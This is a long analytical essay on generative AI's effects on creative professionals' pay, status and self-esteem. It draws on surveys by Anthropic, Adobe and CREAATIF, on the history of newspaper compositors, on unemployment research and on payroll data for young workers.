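Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their work, including 125 in creative jobs (Anthropic, 2025). Almost half of the creatives were writers and about a fifth were visual artists. Of the creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work. A web writer went from 2,000 polished words a day to over 5,000, and a photographer cut the wait for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three.

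Anthropic sells the technology and was also promoting its new interviewing tool. It recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and they knew that an AI was asking the questions. The company acknowledges that this may have attracted people with more experience of AI or a better opinion of it. The participants also seem to have been easy to please, since 99% said they would recommend the interview format. The 97% is therefore best read as a figure for willing users, and the study can't establish that AI caused the improvements they described.

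The same interviews contain plenty of worry. A creative director had stopped hiring a product photographer who charged $2,000 a day, and said "my gain is another creative's loss." Visual artists were fairly satisfied but anxious, while designers were mostly frustrated. That last comparison is weak evidence, because designers, musicians, filmmakers and all other groups except writers and visual artists totaled only about 39 people.

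Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Many professionals were more hopeful about their careers than about AI:

| Creative professionals | Optimistic about their career | Excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 50% |
| Britain | 67% | 36% |
| Japan | 41% | 30% |

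Adobe has the same commercial interest in this survey as in its count of job adverts. It calls the largest group, the 41% who are open to AI but undecided, "still reachable", which is how a company talks about potential customers. It excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, and only 10% of respondents were in its most sceptical group.

Nearly all the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey disliked generative AI, while 42% of the American illustrators in Adobe's survey were excited about it. The Carnegie Mellon survey probably attracted critics, and Adobe's probably reached too few of them. The share of all illustrators who like AI must lie between these results, but neither survey narrows it down much.

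Adobe's figures for individual tasks are more useful because the same kinds of people answered about each task. The table covers professionals who do the task as part of their work.

| Task | Say it needs a great deal of creativity | Use AI for it | Say AI enables untrained people to do it "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 56% | 83% | 51% |
| Researching styles and references | 30% | 86% | 49% |
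| Preparing final files | 31% | 74% | 40% |
| Revising after feedback | 24% | 67% | 40% |
| Reviewing work with clients or colleagues | 27% | 56% | 31% |

The 83% for brainstorming seems to contradict Dowsett's finding that designers keep AI away from their core skills. Some of the difference probably comes from timing and Adobe's choice of respondents. It also depends on what people mean by using AI for ideas. One of Dowsett's designers was happy to use AI as "a source of inspiration, but not as the source to create". That designer could answer yes to Adobe's question and still refuse to sell a generated idea. But a designer who asks AI for 20 suggestions every morning may find this distinction hard to maintain.

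### Why some users keep quiet

Illustrators who refuse to use AI may have to prove that they didn't use it, while people who use it often prefer not to say so. In Anthropic's study, 70% of the creatives mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. One map artist didn't want their brand associated with the stigma around AI.

This stigma also exists outside the arts. In Anthropic's sample of 1,000 people from all kinds of jobs, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker recalled that when a colleague said they hated AI, "I just said nothing." The colleague could easily have taken this for agreement. If enough users stay silent, everyone will overestimate how many of their peers object, and the stigma can persist even after opinions change. Among illustrators, however, enough people do object that speaking up is risky.

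Users also have a financial reason not to tell clients that they use AI. Suppose a designer charges £600 for a brochure that takes her ten hours, or £60 an hour. With AI, she finishes it in four. If she says nothing and keeps the fee, she earns £150 an hour. If the client finds out and insists on paying the old hourly rate, she gets £240. Telling clients can therefore shift the whole benefit of the tool from her to them.

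A client who knows may also decide not to hire her again. One of Dowsett's designers warned that if designers lean on AI too much, clients will notice and think they could make the work themselves. A creative director said she would be very worried about showing AI work to a client, who might type in the same request and get the same picture, and she thought the client would be "a bit cross". Such worries may help explain why, of the tasks in Adobe's table, professionals use AI least for reviewing work with clients, although meetings are also harder to automate.

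A designer can leave a tool unmentioned without deceiving her client. Nobody expects her to list the Photoshop features she used, and most clients wouldn't care that AI had extended a background. Her silence becomes misleading when the client thinks he is paying for her ideas and she knows that they came from a model. Many projects fall between these cases, and a designer who decides for herself what counts as a mere tool has an incentive to define the term broadly.

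Hiding the use of AI can preserve a designer's status while damaging her self-esteem. One graphic designer said she loves her job partly because of the moment when a client tells her that her work is exactly what they wanted. If the idea came from a model and the client doesn't know, the client respects her as much as before, but she may feel that she hasn't earned it. Several designers described using AI for ideas as cheating, which suggests that using it this way would bother them even if nobody found out.

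### Whether taste and direction are scarce enough

An experience director told Dowsett that taste still matters, and that it comes from having done the work. A creative director described it as being able to look at a set of ideas and tell which three will work and which will fail later. Designers will be paid and respected for this judgment only if it is both rare and wanted.

Trained judgement seems to be rare, since expert readers in the experiment with novelists agreed about quality far more than general readers did. But this also means many customers won't notice what an expert notices, so a client who sells to the general public may not need to pay for trained judgement.

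The value of good taste depends on the size of the client. If choosing the better of two designs raises sales by 1%, a company with sales of £50 million gains £500,000 a year in sales, and a café with sales of £200,000 gains £2,000. The company therefore has good reason to hire someone with excellent taste, while the café's owner will probably pick the design he likes.

Even a rare skill can be in surplus if each job needs less of it. In a hypothetical design trade, 100 people charge £60 an hour, and a typical project takes 30 hours of making and 10 of deciding. AI cuts the making to 5 hours, but deciding rises to 15 because there are more versions to compare and more errors to catch. The project now takes 20 hours instead of 40 and costs £1,200 instead of £2,400. If the lower price leads clients to order 30% more projects, there is enough work for 65 people. The other 35 will have to leave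 or offer to work for less, even if they have excellent taste. Everyone keeps their job at the old rate only if clients order twice as many projects.

Newcomers with good taste but no design training can add to the surplus. In Adobe's survey, about half of the professionals who brainstorm thought AI helps untrained people do this "a lot". They thought reviewing work with clients was harder for outsiders to take over. But only 27% of those who do it thought it needs a great deal of creativity, so the part of the job that seems safest is not one that most of them would base their identity on.

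Models may also get better at judging. Ji Han, a design researcher at the University of Exeter, told Dezeen that language models can sometimes match a novice designer but remain far behind experts, and that he doesn't expect this to change. But similar confidence about writing style proved misplaced in the experiment with novelists. In the other direction, one of Dowsett's creative directors had predicted by March 2024 that the role would be irrelevant within two years except for a few craftsmen, but those two years have passed and designers are still working.

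It isn't yet clear how well directing AI will pay. Japanese game recruiters want senior art directors to do it, but much post-editing is poorly paid. Adobe's report on job adverts suggests that the emphasis may shift towards directing and evaluating work, but it doesn't establish what employers will pay for this.

Audiences respect film directors who don't operate the camera because they believe the director made the important decisions. People who see AI-assisted design may give the credit to the software instead of the designer. A creative director complained to Dowsett that people think designers just press a button and the work magically appears.

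Designers also have to believe that they are in charge. All 125 creatives in Anthropic's study wanted to keep control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A designer whose self-esteem depends on directing the AI will find it hard to be proud of a project in which she mostly accepted its suggestions.

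## Earlier losses of skilled work, and experiments

Surveys of illustrators, translators and novelists about generative AI cover only a few years, and hardly any measured self-esteem both before and after the technology arrived. They therefore can't show how far confidence has fallen or whether it recovers.

Older evidence can fill some of this gap. Newspaper compositors, who arranged metal type into pages, lost a scarce skill to computers in the 1970s and 1980s, and we know what happened to their trade. Psychologists have studied unemployment for decades. Experiments can separate losses that usually occur together, such as the loss of status and the loss of income.

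### The compositors' trade

Before computers, newspapers set their text in metal. A Linotype operator typed each article on a 90-key machine that cast every line from molten metal. A compositor, who belonged to the same trade, then arranged the lines into a page, reading the type upside down.

Isidore Cyril Cannon joined the compositors' trade in London in 1942, served a seven-year apprenticeship and later became a sociologist. He writes in *The Compositor in London* that the work required a good education, quick hands, a knowledge of fonts and an eye for design. He interviewed 100 compositors for a study he finished in 1961, and found that they had a more middle-class way of life than other skilled workers. They also had their own pension schemes, convalescent homes, initiation ceremonies and slang. In a comment under Cannon's article, a compositor's daughter recalls that her father always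 distinguished himself from mere "printers".

The skill was scarce partly because the unions limited entry and kept nearly all women out. Cynthia Cockburn describes this in *Brothers* (1983), and Whiki's *Cockburn 1983* reproduces many passages from it. In 1907, an official committee asked the head of the London compositors' union whether anything about the work was unsuitable for women. He said no, but thought it unfair to bring them into a trade where men already worked. In Edinburgh, women had set type for nearly forty years when 300 of them signed a petition against their exclusion. The employers still agreed to train no more women for six years and to put only men on new typesetting machines.

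The compositors had already survived one wave of automation. When the Linotype arrived in the late nineteenth century, hand compositors generally became its operators, so they kept control of the machine that might have replaced them.

### Retraining for photocomposition

Photocomposition replaced the casting of type from molten metal. An operator typed the text into a computer, and a machine projected images of the letters onto photographic paper. Compositors then cut the paper into strips with scalpels and stuck them onto layout sheets with wax.

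For *Brothers*, Cockburn interviewed fifty skilled printing workers. Her research ran from mid-1979 to the end of 1981 at four London newspaper companies, where many compositors had retrained. These men still had jobs, so lost income can't fully explain how they felt.

The new keyboards had the ordinary typewriter layout. Manufacturers could have supplied the Linotype layout, and operators could even have chosen between the two at the start of each shift, but most employers wanted to get rid of the old layout. The plastic machine, the closely spaced keys and the typist's posture made the men feel they were doing "a woman's job". They had been confident working with mechanical equipment, but when a computer failed they had to sit and wait for a technician.

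Their old pride made this harder to accept. The men looked down on typing because women did it. They could either respect their new skill, and so admit that many women were as skilled as they were, or see themselves as men who had lost their skill. Cockburn thinks this dilemma accounts for much of their bitterness.

The book's final chapter, published in Portuguese as *Os homens e a geração de mudanças* (Cockburn, 1998), describes a compositor whose story combines several real cases. He had always thought himself better than unskilled men. During the dispute over photocomposition, he worked temporarily as a milkman, felt degraded, and now looked down on people like himself. Cockburn suggests that such a man could find new status in the computer, or decide that skilled and unskilled men weren't so different after all. The designer who hopes to become a "creative conductor" is trying something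 like the first.

Other printing workers went through a similar change without the same loss. *Masculinity and Material Culture in Technological Transitions* (Stein, 2016) draws on interviews with 31 people, including former press-machinists at a government printing office in Sydney. From 1977, the machinists moved from heavy letterpress machines to faster offset presses. Many retrained willingly and still thought of themselves as craftsmen. They kept running large machines that needed their technical judgement, whereas the compositors had lost both their machines and the work they did with them. The interviews took place more than twenty years after the office closed, so the machinists may have forgotten some of their frustration.

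The Chinese digital painters who still do the faces themselves have kept something similar.

### What the unions secured

In New York, the compositors' union traded its control over technology for job security. It went on strike at the Daily News in May 1974 and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without its members, according to History of Information. That July, the union agreed to let the Daily News and The New York Times automate typesetting in return for what amounted to guaranteed employment for 1,785 workers (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Time's *The Press* reports that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. Four years later, the Times stopped using its 160 Linotypes.

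A newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, also avoided redundancies. Hill (1984), in *From hot metal to cold type*, found that 26 Linotype operators there retrained to type on computer terminals, and 36 compositors learned to cut and paste photographic paper. But the agreement saved jobs partly by preserving unnecessary work. Journalists typed their articles, then the former Linotype operators retyped them. The newspaper already knew it could save money by removing the second step. In 1982 it trained 22 telephonist-typists to enter classified advertisements directly into the computer.

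London's newspapers proposed a plan in the mid-1970s that included retraining, voluntary retirement and severance pay, but union members voted it down. A decade later, Rupert Murdoch moved production to a new plant in Wapping and ran it with workers from outside the traditional printing industry. *Why Wapping*, written in the London Review of Books by a man who had worked on the earlier plan, argues that the unions missed a chance to negotiate the change peacefully. That chance is easier to see in hindsight, but the New York and Christchurch agreements show that a union could get something in return for accepting the machines.

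None of these agreements saved the trade. By the late 1980s, desktop publishing let people lay out a page on an ordinary computer without a compositor. When Cannon revisited the firm where he had trained, he found no compositors, only computer operators whom he considered less skilled. In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the historian Joshua Freeman (2021) finds that New York unions, including the printers', protected their own members' jobs better than those of later generations. CWA reports that Detroit newspapers later offered about 90 workers with lifetime job guarantees $70,000 each to retire early.

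Some compositors adapted. One who commented on Cannon's article moved from metal type through several generations of photographic equipment to Apple computers, and ended his career in packaging. He disagrees that the newer work was easier. But people who left the industry unhappily are less likely to be reading about it decades later, so we can't judge from comments like his how common such careers were.

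### Where the comparison with illustrators fails

Illustrators could not easily get an agreement like the one New York's compositors had. Compositors worked together in one building and had a union that employers had to negotiate with. Most illustrators are freelancers with many clients, and few of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey belonged to a labour organisation. A client who stops commissioning pictures does not owe them retraining or severance pay.

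The compositors' status also depended partly on keeping other people out of the trade. Some of their distress came from doing work they associated with women, whose ability they had refused to recognise. Illustration has long been open to anyone who can find a client, so an illustrator's standing depends more on her skill.

In other ways, an illustrator may have more to lose. A compositor set other people's words, and readers didn't choose a newspaper for its typesetter. An illustrator invents the picture and may have a style that people recognise as hers. Image models are also trained on artists' pictures, whereas photocomposition machines didn't draw on compositors' earlier pages.

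The end of the compositors' trade is a closer parallel to what illustrators face. Compositors were no longer needed once the person who wrote or designed a page could also typeset it. Similarly, an art director who generates her own cover doesn't need an illustrator. But an illustrator can keep drawing without a client and perhaps sell the result, whereas a compositor without a newspaper had little use for his skill.

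### What unemployment takes away

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of hundreds of studies. Paul, Zechmann and Moser (2016) counted 237 of these that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them over a longer period.

The studies that followed people over time are important because distress might cause unemployment. A depressed person may be more likely to lose a job and less likely to find another. Paul and Moser found some evidence of this, but the effect was weak. These studies and natural experiments, such as factory closures in which everyone loses their job regardless of their mental health, indicated that unemployment itself causes distress.

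The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that losing a job might harm people beyond the loss of pay because work also gives them a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, regular activity, and status and identity. Pay is the obvious reason to work, but people may not notice the other benefits until they lose them.

Jahoda's account helps distinguish the losses AI can cause. An illustrator without commissions can still draw every morning, so she may keep the activity and some of the structure. She loses the deadlines, the art directors who discuss her sketches and the sense that somebody is waiting for the picture. A translator who moves to post-editing keeps all of these to some extent. She mostly loses part of her professional identity, so findings about unemployment probably overstate the effect on her.

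Some research links the harm to status and self-esteem more directly. *Unemployment and health* (Picchio, 2023) cites studies in which the effect on mental health became smaller after researchers accounted for factors such as self-esteem or social status, as we would expect if unemployment does some of its damage by lowering self-esteem and status. Another study found that most of the fall in life satisfaction had non-financial causes. However, two of the studies Picchio cites found no negative effect on health.

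How long people suffer is less clear. *Psychological and Physical Well-Being During Unemployment*, a meta-analysis by McKee-Ryan and colleagues, found that the relationship between unemployment and mental health depended on how long people had been out of work. It also depended more on how central work was to their lives than on their education or age. Both findings are relevant to artists, many of whom have built their lives around their work. But the findings cover people who are still unemployed, so they don't show how long an illustrator who has found an office job continues to miss illustration.

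Programmes to help people who remained unemployed reduced their distress moderately, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If distress follows a bell curve, a typical participant would end up less distressed than about 64% of people who received no help. That is a worthwhile improvement for someone who still doesn't have a job, though such programmes can't restore demand for an illustrator's work.

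### Losing a high position

In *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights*, Marr and Thau (2014) argue that people with high status find it harder to perform well after losing some of it. Status is part of how they see themselves, so losing it threatens their self-worth more than it would for someone who never had much.

Quartz's *What CEOs can learn from a baseball player's career-ending move* describes three studies of university students and professional baseball players. The baseball study used salary arbitration, in which an outside panel settles a pay dispute between a player and his team. When a player loses, the panel publicly sides with the team's lower valuation of him. High-status players performed worse after losing status, but low-status players' performance was unaffected.

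The baseball result alone could mislead. Star players have often just had an exceptional season, so many would do worse the next year anyway. Losing a hearing also costs a player money. The studies with students avoid both problems, but a student's position in a temporary group matters much less than a career.

A fall in performance could make the original loss worse. An award-winning illustrator might lose a regular client, become hesitant and deliver a weaker cover to the next client. The Psychologist describes the risk of such a vicious cycle, but suggests it is most likely among people who didn't earn their status through ability and effort. That is somewhat reassuring for illustrators whose reputations rest on their work.

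Marr, Lemay and Park, in *Conflicted About Coworkers*, followed working adults from week to week and found that losing status reduced engagement more among those with supportive colleagues. In a laboratory experiment, people who lost status in a supportive group felt more hurt and threatened. The researchers think such people have mixed feelings about colleagues who are kind to them but respect them less.

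These studies differ from the situation of most creative workers because the baseball player loses status while other players keep theirs, whereas AI can lower the status of a whole profession at once. An illustrator who sees all her colleagues losing clients therefore has less reason to conclude that she is the problem. The studies are more comparable to the case of an artist whose colleagues accuse her of using AI, since she loses status in a group that still respects everyone else.

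### Replacement by a machine or by a person

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs to other people or to robots and software. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% preferred human replacements when the jobs belonged to someone else, but only 40% did when their own job was at risk.

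The researchers explain the reversal by how people compare themselves with whoever or whatever replaces them. A designer replaced by another designer may conclude that the other person is better. She would not normally compare herself with a machine, so losing to one threatens her self-worth less. Participants did, however, see a machine as a greater threat to their economic future. A designer who loses a job to a person can apply for another, but a machine that can do her current job may be able to do the next one too.

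Participants were predicting how they would feel, which people don't always do accurately. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* identifies the perceived risk of losing one's occupation to AI as a source of identity threat. This is compatible with Granulo's result, because a machine can threaten someone's identity but do so less than a human rival would.

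It is much less clear whether the result applies to a model that learned from the artist's own work. Granulo and colleagues published their study before such image generators existed. There are at least three reasons to think that artists might react differently:

- The comparison is harder to dismiss. A factory robot doesn't work like the person it replaces, but when Midjourney produced a squirrel in Chris Haughton's style, viewers could compare it directly with his own.
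- There is often a person involved. If a competitor generates pictures in an illustrator's style and sells them to her client, she has lost to both a machine and a human rival.
- Experts can lose confidence after comparing themselves with software, as some of the trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment did.

However, the model's training could also protect an artist's self-esteem. She can reasonably say that the model is good because it copied people like her. She may then see its success as evidence that her work was valuable, and feel robbed instead of beaten. This would fit the confidence of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey. The writers could not make the same claim, because the model had learned from famous authors and not from them.

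An experiment could investigate the question by showing illustrators similar generated pictures, some from a model trained on their portfolios and some from a model that wasn't. It would measure their self-esteem before they saw the pictures, immediately afterwards and several months later.

The distinction affects what kind of help is useful. One of the researchers told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that after replacement by a robot, teaching people new skills is more important than boosting their self-esteem. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* reports the same advice, emphasizing skills that are difficult to automate. Illustrators can't easily predict which skills those will be in five years. If an artist feels robbed, payment or a say in how companies use her pictures may help her more than retraining or reassurance.

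### Motivation after working with AI

Using AI can change how people feel about work even when nobody loses a job. In a 2025 study in the journal Scientific Reports, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,500 participants in total. Participants did two ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

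Participants did better work on the first task when they used ChatGPT. But when they then worked alone, their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. The improvement in their work didn't last. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), their solo work was sometimes slightly worse than that of people who had never used AI.

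The researchers think AI made people feel less connected to their work because they weren't fully in charge of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants felt more in control but less motivated once they worked alone. Perhaps they found it tedious to write an email themselves after watching ChatGPT write one in seconds.

If the effect extends to creative work, designers who give AI the dull tasks and keep the enjoyable ones might come to enjoy those less. But few people identify with writing emails, and painting a face may hold an illustrator's interest better. The experiments also can't show what happens after months of alternating between work with AI and work without it.

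How much people get to decide seems to matter too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI. The next day, the students wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. One group could only approve or reject what the model produced. Another came up with the idea and outline, then left the drafting and editing to the model. The third worked with the model throughout.

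All three groups took about the same time on the second day, but students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others. They rated their flexibility at 4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10. The quality of their stories also fell by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, relative to students who worked with the model throughout. In essays they wrote afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

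This arrangement resembles the most restrictive kind of post-editing, and the result suggests that letting people choose the idea could preserve some pride without taking longer. But the evidence on pride is fairly weak. A language model coded the essays for ten themes, and the difference in pride narrowly misses the stricter significance threshold needed for ten comparisons. The participants were also students, not professional writers. A copywriter with twenty years' experience might mind the loss of control more, or might care less about yet another product description.

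A better-known result about AI and job satisfaction cannot be treated as evidence. "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied with their work. MIT has since said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are named in the paper's acknowledgements, also warned people not to rely on its findings.

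A trial under way is closer to illustrators' work. In *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) randomly assign people to design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, and will compare the two groups' intrinsic motivation. The trial began in December 2025 and may run until January 2029.

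## Who within a profession loses most

In a 2024 survey of British creative workers, 61% of freelancers said generative AI had reduced their pay, compared with 30% of employees. A minority of British illustrators lost £10,000 or more to it in a year, while just over half knew of no work they had lost to it.

It is harder to say whether beginners or experts lose more. Data from freelance marketplaces suggest that a strong track record gives freelancers little protection, while American payroll data show a growing shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties. Income figures alone can't settle the question, because they don't measure the standing an expert can lose while her income holds up, or the career a beginner can lose before starting it.

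### The CREAATIF survey

Queen Mary University of London led the CREAATIF project with the Alan Turing Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work and several unions. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports on the project's two online surveys, which 283 people answered between June and October 2024, and its three workshops with 52 freelancers.

The first survey went out mainly through unions and the second more widely. Three quarters of the respondents belonged to a union, and 43% had worked in their field for more than 20 years. Performers were the largest group, while only 31 people worked in visual arts and design and 38 in translation. People worried about AI were probably more likely to answer, so differences between groups are more informative than the overall percentages.

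Among all respondents, 61% said that AI had led others to value their work less, 55% that it had reduced their pay and 68% that it had made their work less secure. Work had become less meaningful for 49%, and 68% expected this to happen in future. The 61% is based on respondents' impressions, and clients may actually value their work differently. Since 67% said the support they got from others at work hadn't changed, they may have lost respect mostly from clients and audiences, not colleagues.

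### Differences by contract, age and sex

| Group (number of people) | What they said AI had done | Share | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers (219) | Reduced their pay | 61% | 30% of employees (62) |
| Freelancers (219) | Worsened their terms and conditions | 47% | 27% of employees |
| Freelancers (219) | Raised their productivity | 27% | 46% of employees |
| Aged 41–50 (60) | Made others value their work less | 72% | 61% of everyone |
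| Aged 31–40 (56) | Reduced their chances to learn and progress | 39% | 25% of everyone |
| Over 20 years' experience (122) | Reduced their pay | 62% | 55% of everyone |
| Translators (38) | Made their work less secure | 86% | 68% of everyone |
| Women (144) | Reduced their choice of how, when and where to work | 32% | 16% of men (122) |

The 31-point difference in pay between freelancers and employees is the most convincing, since chance could plausibly produce a gap of only about 13 points between groups of this size. An obvious reason for the difference is that an employer can rarely cut a salary, whereas a client can offer less for the next job. Employees may still lose more when they do lose, since redundancy takes their whole income at once. Someone who lost a job and went freelance would also count as a freelancer here.

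The age differences are much weaker. The 72% is about 43 people, and the figure for the rest of the sample works out at roughly 58%. With five age groups, chance alone would make one stand out this much about one time in five. The survey is therefore too small to establish that people in their forties feel the loss most, though it would make sense if they did, because they have spent twenty years learning a skill and need it to support them for another twenty.

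The youngest respondents gave the most mixed answers. Of the 33 people aged 30 or under, 26% said AI had made their work more meaningful, a noticeably higher share than in other age groups, though this is only eight or nine people. This age group was also the most likely to say AI had harmed their health and wellbeing, while people over 60 were the least likely. The two answers are compatible, since a young designer can enjoy a new tool and also worry about whether she will have a career.

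By their own account, experience didn't protect people. Of those with more than 20 years in their field, 62% said their pay had fallen, compared with an implied figure of about 50% for everyone else. One long-established author felt that clients now think they get "the benefits of my hard-won experience for free". The more experienced group was also more likely to report reduced job security, by 71% to about 66%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

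The survey gives good evidence that women lost more control over their working arrangements than men, but its claim about revenue is unreliable. Katell and colleagues write that 15% of respondents kept less revenue because of AI, and that women experienced this at over twice the rate of men, "60% compared with 32%". These can't be the shares of women and men affected, because both are higher than the overall 15%. Presumably 60% of the 42 or so people affected were women. If so, about 18% of women and 11% of men kept less revenue, a difference that could be due to chance. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* repeats the claim that women lost more revenue, without the figures.

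### How 100 illustrators share the losses

The Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey is the best source on how unequal the losses are, because it asked people how much money they had lost. Its percentages for large losses, which 新京报 reported, cover only illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much money they had lost. Applying them to all illustrators requires an assumption about those who couldn't give an amount.

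The middle column below assumes that these people lost as much as those who gave a figure. The last column assumes that half of the illustrators who had lost work couldn't estimate the amount, and that everyone in that half lost less than £2,500. Their losses could be that small if people remember large losses better than small ones.

| Out of 100 illustrators | Same losses as those who gave a figure | Half couldn't estimate, and lost little |
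|---|---|---|
| Have not knowingly lost work to AI | 54 | 54 |
| Lost at least £2,500 in a year | 23 | 12 |
| Lost at least £5,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Lost at least £10,000 | 11 | 6 |

The rows for smaller losses also include people with larger losses. In the middle column, another 23 people lost some work, but less than £2,500 worth. Some of them may have lost nothing in the past year, because the survey counts a job lost to AI at any time.

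We can assume typical losses of £1,000 for these 23 people, £3,500 for the 5 in the next band, £7,000 for the 7 above them and £15,000 for the 11 at the top. The average loss across all 100 is then about £2,500. But 77 of them lost £1,000 or less, and the top 11 account for about 65% of the total loss. A fund that paid every illustrator £2,500 would overcompensate most of them and leave most of the top 11's losses uncovered.

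The size of a loss in pounds doesn't show who is in most difficulty either. Only illustrators who earned at least £10,000 could lose that much, so the top group must have had reasonably good incomes before. Someone who earned £4,000 from illustration and lost all of it would be in a lower band than someone whose income fell from £60,000 to £50,000.

Average income can rise while most people lose work. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 members of Britain's Association of Photographers reported a 10% rise in income, although 58% of them had lost work to AI. For example, if ten photographers each earn £20,000, and six of them fall to £18,000 while four rise to £28,000, their average income rises by 10%. Many of the photographers surveyed may instead have replaced the jobs they lost.

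### Three patterns with the same average

AI could redistribute work within a profession in at least three ways. It could help novices more than experts, so that experts can no longer charge much more. It could replace competent but less well-known artists, while famous ones keep their clients. It could also take over the simple jobs on which beginners used to start.

The next example uses an invented profession of 100 illustrators whose total income falls by 10%.

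| Invented yearly income | Before AI | Levelling | Loss of the middle | Loss of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 beginners | £10,000 | £12,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| 60 established illustrators | £25,000 | £22,000 | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| 10 famous illustrators | £80,000 | £66,000 | £84,000 | £81,000 |
| Average | £26,000 | £23,400 | £23,400 | £23,400 |

If a survey published only the average, readers couldn't tell these cases apart. The average could also mislead them about the direction of change. If the beginners in the last column gave up and stopped answering surveys, the average would be £33,000, which would look like a rise of more than a quarter.

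### Evidence for levelling

Freelancers with the best records on Upwork lost at least as much work as others, and clients there now give less weight to reputation and more to price. In translation, many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and less experienced people have been taking it. Katell and colleagues found that people with long experience were less likely than those with ten years or less to say AI had made others value their work more.

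However, these cases mostly show experts losing their advantage rather than novices gaining. Marketplace demand for routine writing fell for both novices and veterans, though perhaps slightly more for veterans.

The least active illustrators on Pixiv posted more after AI arrived, but they don't need a client to post a picture, so this is weak evidence about who gets paid.

### Evidence for loss of the middle

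Participants in the CREAATIF workshops thought fame would protect people. One said those who lose out would not be "the people at the top, like Taylor Swift," but those nearer the bottom. Some evidence about novelists supports this, since readers look for favourite authors by name, and respondents to the Cambridge survey thought formulaic genres were in more danger than literary fiction. Agents' reports to AI Central that some illustrators had thrived are also consistent with it, though agents mostly represent people who are already successful.

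Fame seems to protect illustrators less than novelists, because a client who likes an illustrator's style may be satisfied with an imitation. Katell and colleagues describe Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name appeared in the prompts for at least 93,000 images made with Stable Diffusion. He worries that generated pictures will make his own work hard to find. Obscure illustrators don't have this problem, because people don't use their names in prompts.

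Loss of the middle is the least tested of the three patterns. Testing it would require comparing the incomes of famous and lesser-known artists before and after image generators arrived, but surveys rarely record how well known an artist is.

### Evidence for loss of entry

Beginners in creative work usually start with small, simple jobs, which are the ones AI does best. Nearly all the marketplace work that disappeared after ChatGPT's release consisted of short jobs. Japanese game recruiters have noticed fewer openings for simpler art jobs.

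The essay *Dream machine* (2026) lists the creative jobs its author considers most at risk, including those of concept artists who produce variations on an existing design, junior 3D modellers, stock illustrators and in-house copywriters. The list is the author's judgement rather than a count, but it agrees with what the recruiters said.

Interviews with software engineers show how a junior's work can disappear without anyone deciding to cut the job. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior engineers described using AI for routine code, documentation and first attempts at fixing bugs, which juniors used to handle. One of them, whose company had let many juniors go, asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription". Similarly, an art director who saves time by generating her own rough sketches may never notice that she has stopped hiring an assistant.

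Juniors used to offer employers cheap work now and the prospect of skilled work later. AI competes only with the cheap work. But freelance illustrators' clients rarely pay for the prospect of later work, because they have no reason to expect that an illustrator they helped at 23 will still work for them at 35. The loss of entry-level work could therefore be worse in freelance trades than in companies that train their own staff.

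### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI harms beginners comes from the records of the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their analysis of these records in August 2026, using between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

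Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help with tasks they still do themselves. These findings are what we would expect from a loss of entry, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe them as early indicators, not proof that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

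The main objection concerns timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for them, the period after the release added almost nothing to the explanation.

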